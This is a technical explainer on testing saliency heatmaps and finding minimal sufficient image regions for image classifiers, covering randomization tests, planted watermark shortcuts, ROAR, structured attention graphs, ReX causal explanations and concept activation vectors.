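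Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when the top layers are randomized, because the lower layers stay intact. Whatever the lower layers don't respond to, such as the smooth surface of a lake, stays irrelevant to the output. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. The team proves that if two equally large sets of units connect to the next layer with random weights, and one set is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the weaker set outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. In networks with *skip connections*, which copy a layer's input past the layer, randomizing one layer may leave even the class scores largely unchanged, as the team showed for ResNet-34.

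The same team compared heatmaps with the measured effect of blurring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, although they do worse in the randomization test. Several members of the team helped develop LRP, and blurring has its own faults, but neither problem affects the argument about noise.

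The test is therefore best used to reject methods. A method is no use for debugging if its heatmaps stay the same after every layer is randomized, even on pictures with several objects. A large change proves much less, because heatmaps of pure noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still treats low similarity after randomization as evidence that its heatmaps show what the model responds to. Where the sign of a heatmap value has a meaning, the comparison should keep it, because taking absolute values can hide the change and make integrated gradients appear to fail.

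### Planting a known feature

A more direct test is to build a task in which the developer knows what the network must use. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, one from each of two groups of five classes. The label was always the object from the first group, so in a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, only the espresso mattered. A ResNet-18 learned to name the right object in about 77% of the pairs. In their example heatmaps, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. For networks not trained on this task, both methods highlighted the two pictures alike.

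These results are encouraging, but Yona and Greenfeld judged the heatmaps by eye, and the planted feature was an entire photograph. A planted-feature test also needs a control in which the same feature is present but useless to the classifier, because otherwise a method that highlights anything conspicuous would pass.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in *Feature salience*. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and some text. In the *confounded* training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried the watermark, which made it a shortcut. In the *balanced* data, half of each class carried it. A third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, one for each combination of five random data splits and five random starting points.

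The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same watermark proportions as their training data, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods. They divided the average absolute weight of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whatever the training data. The watermark covers an eighth of the picture, so at a ratio of 2 it receives about a quarter of the total weight. If the heatmaps reflected what the networks had learned from the labels, the ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

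The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains, for the confounded and balanced networks together. Deconvolution is a forerunner of guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with gradients, and the two LRP variants use different rules to distribute relevance.

| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark informative in training |
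|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector (no network) | 39% | 0% |
| The image's own pixel values (no network) | 51% | 0% |

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with lightness as a separate input channel. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. The networks relied heavily on this brightness difference, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced test images. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of heatmap weight on the lightness channel depended mainly on the brightness of the test image, whether or not the training data contained the shortcut.

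Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features dominate the heatmaps, largely regardless of what the network has learned. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply by the pixel's value, and LRP-ε does nearly the same in networks of this type. This explains part of the effect, because bright pixels have high values and so get large weights. When the team reversed the colour encoding so that zero meant white, the networks were about as accurate as before, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and for integrated gradients in two of the three training versions. A different baseline might therefore reduce the problem.

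A feature can also affect a classifier without being informative about the label. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs carried one, so the watermark did disturb them, and a faithful heatmap should show that. The balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath, which Clark and colleagues call suppression, so some of the weight on the watermark may be faithful. Even so, a developer could not have used these heatmaps to tell a network with a shortcut from one without, which is what matters most for debugging.

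The experiments used one small network design per task, default settings and absolute weights. They did not include Grad-CAM, occlusion or mask optimization, so the result may not extend to those methods.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) used retraining to separate the loss of evidence from the effect of an unfamiliar picture in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an uninformative value, then trains a new network on the altered images so that such images are familiar to it. If accuracy still drops a lot, the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the picture lacks. Many popular methods were no better at finding these pixels than random choice. Only some methods that combine many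 noisy gradient heatmaps, such as SmoothGrad-Squared, did better.

One objection is that the deletion itself can reveal the class. If a heatmap traces a horse exactly, deleting the pixels it marks brightest leaves a horse-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise horses by that hole, so the heatmap gets a poor score even though it is accurate.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) measured this leak on small logical puzzles. Each puzzle is a short row of numbers, and the correct answer follows from rules such as "both of these inputs must be positive". Some inputs have no effect on the answer. The researchers hid every input that scored no higher in the heatmap than the top-scoring irrelevant input, and retrained the network. They also calculated how accurate a solver could be from the visible inputs and sensible guesses about the hidden ones. The retrained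 networks exceeded this accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points for integrated gradients and 21 for Grad-CAM, so the pattern of hidden inputs must have revealed something about the answer, at least in the more complex puzzles.

Retraining also changes the classifier under examination. Suppose a network recognises horses only by the copyright tag, and a heatmap correctly highlights the tag. After the tag is deleted, the new network learns to use the horse's shape, and accuracy barely drops. ROAR would then give a low score to the heatmap that exposed the fault. ROAR measures how much information about the label the pixels contain, which helps in understanding a dataset but doesn't show which pixels a particular network uses. It also takes a lot of computation, because it requires newly trained networks for every method and every fraction of deleted pixels.

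### Perturbing the image slightly

To test stability, a developer changes the image in a way that people can't see and that doesn't alter the prediction, then checks whether the heatmap also stays the same. Adding a little random noise is the easy version. Adebayo and colleagues cite two harsher versions. For one of them, described in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for the most damaging perturbations and found some that left the predicted class unchanged but produced a very different heatmap.

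Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, shifted every image by a constant $s$ and corrected for it in the first layer. If that layer computes $Wx + \beta$, the corrected one computes

$$W(x+s) + (\beta - Ws) = Wx + \beta,$$

so the two networks give the same output for every picture. Their gradients are equal too. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value gives a pixel of 0.2 with a derivative of 3 a weight of 0.6 before a shift of 1, and 3.6 after it. Integrated gradients has the same fault if the baseline stays at zero, and avoids it if the baseline shifts along with the image. Clark and colleagues' reversed colours changed the heatmaps for much the same reason.

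An unstable heatmap isn't always wrong, because a network's gradients can change sharply between two nearly identical images, and a faithful heatmap of those gradients must change too. Stability alone also proves little, since an edge detector is very stable. A method should have to pass both the stability test and the randomization test, because random noise fails the first and an edge detector fails the second.

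### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a method that passes every test can be useless for some questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the weights add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's weight depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

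The theorems concern a user who has only the weights and wants to know how the classifier behaves near the image. For example, the user might want to know whether the score for "horse" would fall if the tag were slightly fainter. Let $t$ be the strength of the tag, with $t = 0$ in the baseline and $t = 1$ in the photograph. The three networks below all output 0 at $t = 0$ and 0.8 at $t = 1$.

| Network | Output as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 | Weight of the tag | Output at $t = 0.9$ |
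|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | Reaches 0.8 at $t = 0.5$, then stays level | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| C | Reaches 1 at $t = 0.5$, then falls to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 |

Completeness requires the weight to be 0.8 in every case, but making the tag fainter lowers A's output, leaves B's unchanged and raises C's. Linearity extends the problem to many features.

Any rule that turns the weights into a yes or no can be scored by adding the rate at which it correctly answers yes to the rate at which it correctly answers no. Blind guessing scores 1. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no rule can guarantee a higher score if the possible networks are varied enough to include curves like these, as neural networks easily are.

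This is a worst-case result. Trained networks may usually behave more like A, in which case the weights would be informative. The theorems don't cover plain gradients or mask optimization, which are not complete. They also don't limit what someone can learn by running the classifier, making the tag fainter and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the classifier directly in this way once the user has stated exactly what they want to know.

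### Either feature or both

Heatmaps also lose information about how features combine. Let $a$ be 1 if the tag is in the picture and $b$ be 1 if a horse is, with both 0 in the baseline. Consider two classifiers with these scores for "horse":

| Score | Tag and horse | Tag only | Horse only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper classifier needs only one of the two features, so it classifies a car with a tag as a horse, and removing the tag from a horse photograph doesn't change its output. The lower classifier needs both features, so it doesn't classify the tagged car as a horse, but it misses the horse once the tag is removed.

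To compute integrated gradients for the photograph with both features, set $a = b = \alpha$ and let $\alpha$ go from 0 to 1. The score $\min(1, 2\alpha)$ rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and is level afterwards, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. For $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ the order is reversed. In each case

$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \mathrm{IG}_b = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

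Shapley values also give 0.5 to each feature, for the same reason that the two regions in the earlier example were equal. The heatmaps are identical, and both are correct by their methods' definitions, so a better approximation or finer resolution would not make them differ. Plain gradients do differ between the classifiers, but they are 0 for both features of the upper one, so its heatmap would be blank.

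Evaluating all four combinations separates the classifiers at once. With $v$ for the score, the *interaction* of the two features is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{tag}) - v(\text{horse}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

which is $-1$ for the upper classifier and $+1$ for the lower one. A negative value means that the features can replace each other, and a positive value that they depend on each other. A heatmap has no place for this number because it belongs to a pair of regions.

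Schwenke and Atzmueller's puzzles test the same relations on trained networks. They combine "and", "or" and "exclusive or", the last of which requires exactly one input to be positive. The researchers compared 14 attribution methods on convolutional networks and transformers that solved the puzzles without error. A method should rank the inputs that determine the answer above the irrelevant ones. Integrated gradients was the most reliable, but it placed at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in 25% of cases. KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did so in 40% of cases, and Grad-CAM in 49%. All the methods performed poorly on "exclusive or".

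The researchers also built simple classifiers out of the weights and measured how often they matched the network's decisions. With integrated gradients, classifiers using weights averaged over pairs of input values matched 63% of the decisions, compared with 50% for single values. Many heatmaps together can therefore show some information about combinations that a single heatmap doesn't.

Short rows of numbers differ greatly from photographs, and Grad-CAM in particular relies on the spatial feature maps of image networks, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to image classifiers. Schwenke and Atzmueller expect "exclusive or" to be rare in images. But they expect "and" and "or" to be common, since an object has several parts, each of which can take several forms. These are the two relations that the heatmaps above confuse.

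### Where, but not what

A heatmap assigns weights to locations in an image, so it cannot separate properties found at the same location, such as colour, texture, size and blur. If the heatmap for a husky is bright over its fur, the classifier may be using the colour of the fur, its texture or the outline of the body. A developer can test this by changing the fur's colour while keeping its texture, or changing its texture while keeping its colour. When a property affects the whole image, as blur from one hospital's scanner would, the heatmap may not highlight any particular area. Clark and colleagues could measure the weight of lightness only because they had given it its own input channel.

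What a bright region means also depends on which question the heatmap answers. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that users often want to know why a classifier chose "husky" *and not* "shih-tzu", while most methods only explain "husky". Suppose the dog's body adds 4 to the score of both breeds, and its blue eyes add 2 to "husky" and nothing to "shih-tzu". A heatmap for "husky" is brightest on the body, while a heatmap for the difference between the two scores highlights only the eyes. For "dog" rather than "cat", the eyes might not matter at all. Both heatmaps of the husky can be faithful, but someone who uses one to answer the other's question will look for the fault in the wrong place.

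Elisha and colleagues propose measures that track the gap between two classes' scores as the program blacks out the highlighted pixels, and others that treat related classes as a group. These measures help in choosing a heatmap method for comparing classes, but they don't identify which property of the highlighted pixels affected the scores.

### What a tested heatmap can confirm

Heatmaps are most useful when a developer already suspects that a classifier relies on something with a definite location, such as the copyright tag. Suppose the heatmap method has passed the randomization test and has given a planted tag much more weight when the tag was informative than when it was useless. If the method then highlights the copyright tag in a picture, that is good evidence that the classifier depends on that corner of that picture, and the developer can confirm it by cutting the tag out. Clark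 and colleagues' results don't undermine the original discovery of the tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues' evidence from edited photographs doesn't depend on why the heatmap highlighted the tag.

Occlusion needs the least interpretation because each weight is the measured effect on the classifier's output of covering one patch with one filling. Each weight supports a claim about that patch and filling, but not about combinations of patches.

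Comparing two networks on the same photographs is safer than interpreting one heatmap, because any conspicuous edges are the same for both. In the watermark experiments, every method gave the watermark slightly more weight in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. The difference was hard to see in most of the plotted distributions, but over 1,440 test photographs it was far too consistent to be chance. The comparison network must have been trained on images containing the feature, because the watermark received the most weight in networks trained without any watermarks.

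A dark region is weaker evidence than a bright one. The classifier that needs only one of the tag and the horse has a gradient of zero for both, and a classifier can ignore a feature in one picture but rely on it in another. Heatmaps are also less helpful when nobody has a particular shortcut in mind to check for. Adebayo and others examined this situation in 2022 with new measures and a blinded study of unknown shortcuts.

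## Searching for image regions that are enough for a prediction

A program can test whether a classifier needs two regions together or only one of them by searching through combinations of regions and recording the classifier's confidence in each. The Oregon State team turned to this approach after noticing an odd result in their own heatmap scores, which they describe in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*. In a photograph of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but the confidence stayed high when the team removed that patch. The network must also have been able to recognise the bus from the rest of the picture.

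### What counts as enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide an image into patches and look for small sets of patches that keep nearly all of the classifier's confidence. Let $f_c(S)$ be the confidence in class $c$ when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible and a baseline image fills the rest, and let $f_c(x)$ be the confidence for the full image. Then $S$ is a *minimal sufficient region* if

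$$f_c(S) \ge 0.9\,f_c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_c(T) < 0.9\,f_c(x)\ \text{ for every smaller set } T \subsetneq S.$$

If the classifier is 80% confident on the full image, the region must reach 72% by itself. A sufficient region is minimal if no smaller part of it is enough on its own, so the same image can have one minimal region of three patches and another of eight.

### Beam search on a 7 by 7 grid

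Shitole and colleagues use a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each about 2% of the picture. These 49 patches form about 8.2 billion different sets of 10, far too many to test for even one photograph. *Beam search* tests a tiny fraction of them by growing several promising sets side by side. With a beam width of 15, it works like this:

1. An attribution method supplies a heatmap, and the program averages the weights within each patch.
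2. The 15 patches with the highest weights become the 15 starting sets.
3. The program tries adding patches to each set, one at a time, using the 15 highest-weighted patches that the set does not yet contain. This gives 225 candidates.
4. The classifier processes all the candidates, and the program keeps the 15 with the highest confidence.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the sets reach 90% of the original confidence.

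Growing the sets from one patch to 10 takes nine rounds, or about 2,000 evaluations. The search took about 28 seconds per photograph on average on a single graphics processor, compared with 11 seconds for a beam width of three.

The heatmap limits which patches the search can add. A set of $k$ patches can only gain a patch that the heatmap ranks among the top $15 + k$, so a region of 10 patches can never contain any of the 25 lowest-ranked patches. If the heatmap gives a copyright tag too little weight, the search will miss it even when the tag alone would be enough for the prediction. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on a particular corner should add that corner to the starting sets by hand.

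Beam search may also discard a small set that would have led to a smaller region, so a region that reaches the threshold is not always minimal. Fully checking whether a region of 10 patches is minimal requires testing 1,022 smaller sets of those patches, about half the work of the search itself.

### How small the regions are, and how many there are

Shitole and colleagues published their main results in 2021, for VGGNet, an older convolutional network, on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Beam search found a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, or 20% of the area, in about 80% of the photographs. The 10 patches that Grad-CAM or I-GOS ranked highest were enough for only about 50%. Beam search has an advantage in this comparison because it maximises the confidence being measured. The result still shows that these heatmaps often miss small regions that are enough for the network.

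The number of regions per photograph is less certain. Many of the regions that a search finds are near copies of each other, so the team counted only regions that differ substantially. When regions could not share any patch, the mean was 1.87 per photograph and the most common number was two. When they could share one patch, the mean was 4.51 and the most common number was three. But the same paper also reports how many photographs have each number of regions:

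| Overlap allowed | One region | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared patch | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One shared patch | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the means. If 59% of the photographs have one region, the most common number is one, not three. The photographs in the lower row contribute 1.45 to the mean, so the remaining 10% would need about 30 regions each to raise it to 4.51, but according to the paper, a search with a beam width of 15 returns at most 15 regions.

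The team's later review, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reports that about 30% of the images have more than one region when regions may share one patch. This figure fits the table better than the means do. The review also gives the number of photographs as 5,000 instead of 50,000. It is safest to conclude that a substantial minority of photographs, perhaps a third, have several clearly different sufficient regions, and that a single region may be an adequate summary for the others.

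### Building a structured attention graph

A list of regions doesn't show which patches matter most within each one, so Shitole and colleagues arrange the regions in a *structured attention graph* (SAG). The roots of the graph are three regions chosen to overlap as little as possible. The program selects them one by one, each time taking the candidate whose largest overlap with any region already selected is smallest.

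The program then deletes one patch at a time from each root. Every deletion creates a new node, which shows the remaining patches and the classifier's confidence given only those patches. The program repeats this for each new node but stops wherever the confidence is below 40%, because the graph would otherwise become too large to read.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, horse and car, and a photograph has four patches that matter: the horse's head, its legs, a copyright tag and a piece of meadow.

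| Visible patches | Confidence in "horse" |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 |
| Head and legs | 0.90 |
| Tag and meadow | 0.88 |
| Head and tag | 0.48 |
| Head and meadow | 0.46 |
| Legs and tag | 0.44 |
| Legs and meadow | 0.22 |
| Head only | 0.45 |
| Tag only | 0.42 |
| Legs only | 0.20 |
| Meadow only | 0.10 |

The threshold is 90% of 0.95, or 0.855. Only two pairs reach it, and any set of three patches contains one of these pairs, so the photograph has exactly two minimal sufficient regions. The SAG has "head and legs" and "tag and meadow" as its roots, with the single patches below them. We can read it as a rule:

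$$\text{horse} = (\text{head and legs})\ \text{or}\ (\text{tag and meadow}).$$

This rule predicts that covering the whole horse will not change the classification, but that covering the legs and the meadow will. A heatmap that gives all four patches similar weights supports neither prediction. The second root is also clear evidence of a fault, because it contains no part of the horse.

Real SAGs can also help explain wrong predictions. VGGNet classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because a fence on the shore looked like one. In the SAG, the fence and its reflection in the water together gave a confidence of over 83%, while the fence alone gave 52%. The network was therefore using the reflection as additional evidence, although the reflection was not enough by itself. In the team's user study, people predicted the network's response to partly covered images better with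 SAGs than with heatmaps.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Hana Chockler, Joseph Halpern and David Kelly reached similar definitions from the theory of actual causality, which tries to define precisely when one event caused another. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) use an election with three voters to show why an outcome can have several explanations. If a candidate needs only one vote to win and all three voters choose her, each vote explains the victory by itself. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might explain the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws. Chockler and Halpern reject an earlier definition by other researchers, under which the only explanation would be all three votes together, or all of the cat's parts together.

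In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) distinguish three kinds of region. Let $V$ be the set of all pixels and $C(S)$ the class with the highest confidence when only the pixels in $S$ are visible, so $C(V)$ is the original prediction.

| Explanation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | $C(S) = C(V)$ |
| Necessary | $C(V \setminus S) \ne C(V)$ |
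| Complete | Both of the above |

In each case, no smaller subset of $S$ may meet the same condition. In the horse example, the head and legs are sufficient but not necessary, because the tag and meadow preserve the prediction when the horse is removed. A necessary region must include one patch from each of these two pairs, such as the head and the tag. A complete region needs three patches, such as the head, legs and tag.

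These definitions depend only on which class scores highest, not on how confident the classifier is. ResNet-50 classified one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence on the sufficient region alone was only 0.04. With 1,000 classes, 0.04 can be the highest score. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require at least a fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence. With $\delta = 0.9$, their sufficient explanations would correspond closely to the regions that beam search looks for. They also define a *1-complete* explanation, which must reproduce the original confidence exactly. For the washbasin, this required 82% of the image.

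### Finding the regions without access to the network's internals

Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set of pixels is a minimal explanation of any of these kinds is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is always fast on large images. Their program, ReX, therefore looks for approximate answers and needs only the classifier's outputs.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how ReX first ranks the pixels. ReX cuts the image into four rectangles at random and runs the classifier on every combination of them. A rectangle's *responsibility* is 1 divided by the number of parts in the smallest combination that includes it and produces the original prediction. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains that a part that is enough by itself has a responsibility of 1, and a part that needs four others has 1/5. ReX then divides each responsible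 rectangle into four again. If a rectangle is enough only together with another, ReX keeps the other fully visible while it divides the first. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility. One unlucky cut could distort the ranking, so ReX repeats the procedure from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results.

To find a sufficient region, ReX starts with an empty image and adds pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier predicts the original class. To find a complete region, it works on two images at once, adding each pixel to the empty image and removing it from the original. It stops when the classifier predicts the original class for the first image with enough confidence and no longer predicts it for the second. In 2025, Kelly and Chockler reported that computing all the types of explanation took about 6 seconds per image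 for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and about 16 seconds for Swin-T, a vision transformer.

Averaged over three networks, the sufficient regions covered about 4% of the image when ReX ranked the pixels and 14% when LIME did. ReX's 4% is not comparable with the 20% from beam search, because ReX only had to recover the winning class and can select single pixels instead of whole patches. A small part of the image is often enough to recover the winning class, but reproducing the original confidence exactly takes much more. The regions that did so covered 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's.

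Removing a complete region can also suggest what distinguished the predicted class from its closest competitor. ResNet-50 recognised a colobus monkey in one picture, and the complete region included the monkey's muzzle. Without that region, the network classified the picture as a guenon, another kind of monkey, so it apparently used the muzzle to tell the two apart.

The deletion score is also harder to interpret for images with several sufficient regions. Chockler and colleagues found four separate regions in a photograph of a starfish, each enough for the correct class. The heatmap of responsibilities had a very good normalised insertion score of 0.97 but a poor deletion score of 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a photograph of a bison with a single important area. The confidence falls slowly for the starfish because all four regions have to be removed. A poor deletion score may therefore reflect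 how the network works on that image rather than a bad heatmap, but deletion can still be useful for comparing two heatmaps of the same image.

Not every dataset contains images with several regions that are each enough for the prediction. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) used ReX on medical images and reports that multiple explanations did not occur in its datasets.

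### Transformers and convolutional networks

Sufficient regions can also be used to compare network designs. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) used a beam search of width 5 to find these regions in 5,000 ImageNet photographs for 13 networks, with a blurred baseline image. They then deleted patches from each region, as in a SAG, and counted the partial regions that kept at least half of the original confidence.

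| Network | Regions per image | Patches per region | Partial regions with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 (older convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
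| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network *compositional* if it adds up evidence from many patches, so that losing one lowers its confidence only a little. They call it *disjunctive* if it can use any of several small regions but loses most of its confidence when one of them is incomplete. Swin-T is more compositional, and the ResNet-50 with newer training is more disjunctive. The distilled DeiT-S learned partly by imitating the outputs of a convolutional network, and it also resembles one in this respect.

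The difference in the number of regions is small and depends on how the networks were trained. VGG19 and the older ResNet-50 have fewer regions than any of the transformers in the study, so "many small regions" describes only convolutional networks with newer training. The difference in the number of partial regions, shown in the last column, is much larger. Region size explains part of it, since a region of eight patches has four times as many subsets as one of six. But ConvNeXt-T has nine times as many partial regions as the newer ResNet-50, even though their regions are about the same size.

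ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers, so Jiang and colleagues changed these choices one at a time to find the cause. Reducing the area that each filter covers lowered the number of partial regions from 5,360 to 3,090. Replacing *layer normalization*, which rescales all the features of an image together, with *batch normalization*, which rescales each feature separately, lowered it further to 673. The number and size of the sufficient regions hardly changed in the second step, so region size cannot explain the drop. The same replacement in a version of Swin-T reduced the count from 4,276 to 943. The type of normalization therefore seems to matter more than whether the network uses attention or convolution. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization allows a few very active features to dominate the prediction, and found this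 dominance in the last block of the ConvNeXt variants.

These differences affect what a developer can conclude from covering one region. If a disjunctive network can also recognise the horse, covering a copyright tag may leave its confidence unchanged, so the developer should also test the image with the horse covered and the tag visible. A compositional network would be more likely to show a small drop in confidence when the tag is covered.

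Regions that are enough for one network may also not be enough for another. When the team made iGOS++ heatmaps for the older convolutional networks and showed the highlighted pixels to the other networks, the insertion scores were high on all of them. Heatmaps made for ConvNeXt networks gave much lower scores on the older ones. The older networks seem to use a smaller set of features, which the newer ones also recognise. A developer who replaces a classifier should repeat the search even if the new one makes the same predictions.

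### When more of the image lowers the confidence

Reading a SAG as a rule made of "and" and "or" assumes that the classifier is *monotonic*, meaning that revealing more of the image never removes the prediction. Kelly and Chockler give a counterexample in which ResNet-50 recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels. When they revealed at most 20 more pixels, the network classified the image as an eft, a young newt. It returned to "ladybug" when the whole photograph was visible. In the washbasin photograph, the complete region had a confidence of 0.76, higher than the 0.6 for the entire image.

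A sufficient region therefore shows only that the classifier predicts the class when the specified baseline fills the rest of the image. It doesn't guarantee that every picture containing the region gets that class. A stricter definition requires the region to keep the class whatever other parts of the image are visible. Kelly and Chockler prove that this definition is equivalent to the explanations used in formal logic when it covers all possible inputs. Their program cannot check that many images, so it tests only those produced as it adds and removes pixels in one order.

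A simple check is to reveal random selections of the other patches alongside each root of a SAG. If the confidence stays high, the rule is a reasonable summary. If it often falls, some of the other patches count against the class, and a rule without "not" cannot represent that effect.

### The filling, the grid and the background

Most of a masked image consists of replacement pixels, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Shitole and colleagues used black for their main results. When they used a blurred version of the image instead, more photographs had a sufficient region of any given size. They suspect that the edges around black areas lower the classifier's confidence, but information that remains in the blurred surroundings may also contribute to the difference. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) points out that ReX inserts its masking value after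 the image has been preprocessed, so the value does not necessarily correspond to black.

Chockler and colleagues defend masking by arguing that covering one pixel does not alter the others, just as a person who steps in front of a bus does not change the parts of the bus that remain visible. They are right about the pixels, but a picture that is 96% black is still unlike anything in the training data. Chockler and Halpern more cautiously suggest that pixels may have causal connections that current methods ignore.

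On a 7 by 7 grid, the search cannot separate a small tag from whatever shares its patch, so the grass may appear necessary when only the tag is. The program also smooths the borders of each patch to avoid sharp corners, which reveals a little of the neighbouring patches. On a 14 by 14 grid, a region covering 20% of the image would contain about 40 patches, and the same beam search would need almost 9,000 evaluations. Finer grids also make adversarial masks more likely, and a region of a few scattered pixels with a confidence of 0.04 may be one.

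Some predictions have no useful sufficient region. If a classifier outputs "no tumour" for a completely blank scan, the smallest sufficient region for that prediction is empty. Chockler and Halpern observe that ranking pixels does not help here, because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain. They suggest using a net of visible pixels with gaps smaller than the smallest possible tumour, to show that no tumour could fit in the gaps. They do not test this suggestion.

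A region can be sufficient for a bad reason, as the printed character on the chest X-rays was. The definition does not require the region to show the object, which helps with debugging because a sufficient region in the background gives the developer a specific suspicion to test. Kelly and Chockler allow another image to serve as the filling, which suggests testing the region by placing it on pictures of other classes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag and the sports car. If the classifier still predicts the original class, it relies on the region even when the rest of the image shows something else.

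## Explaining a prediction by concepts and their arrangement

A minimal sufficient region, like a heatmap, shows which part of an image a classifier relies on but not which property of that part it uses. Concept methods search the network's internal features for that property. Some start from examples that people supply, and others extract concepts without labels. Structural methods then describe how the concepts combine, as a weighted sum or a graph.

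### Fitting a direction to examples

A developer may want to know whether "striped" matters to a network's score for "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for such questions, *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV). The developer collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and records the activations $a(x)$ that each photograph $x$ produces in one layer of the network. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept's direction is the unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and pointing toward the striped side.

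Let $g_c$ be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for class $c$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept in image $x$ is

$$S_c(x) = \nabla g_c\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

With two activations, a gradient of $(3, -1)$ and a direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$ give a sensitivity of $1.8 - 0.8 = 1$, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The *TCAV score* is the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which this is true:

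$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_c : S_c(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

A high TCAV score can be meaningless. In the last layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the same for every image, and any direction gets a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer. Even a significant score doesn't show how strong the effect is, because TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity.

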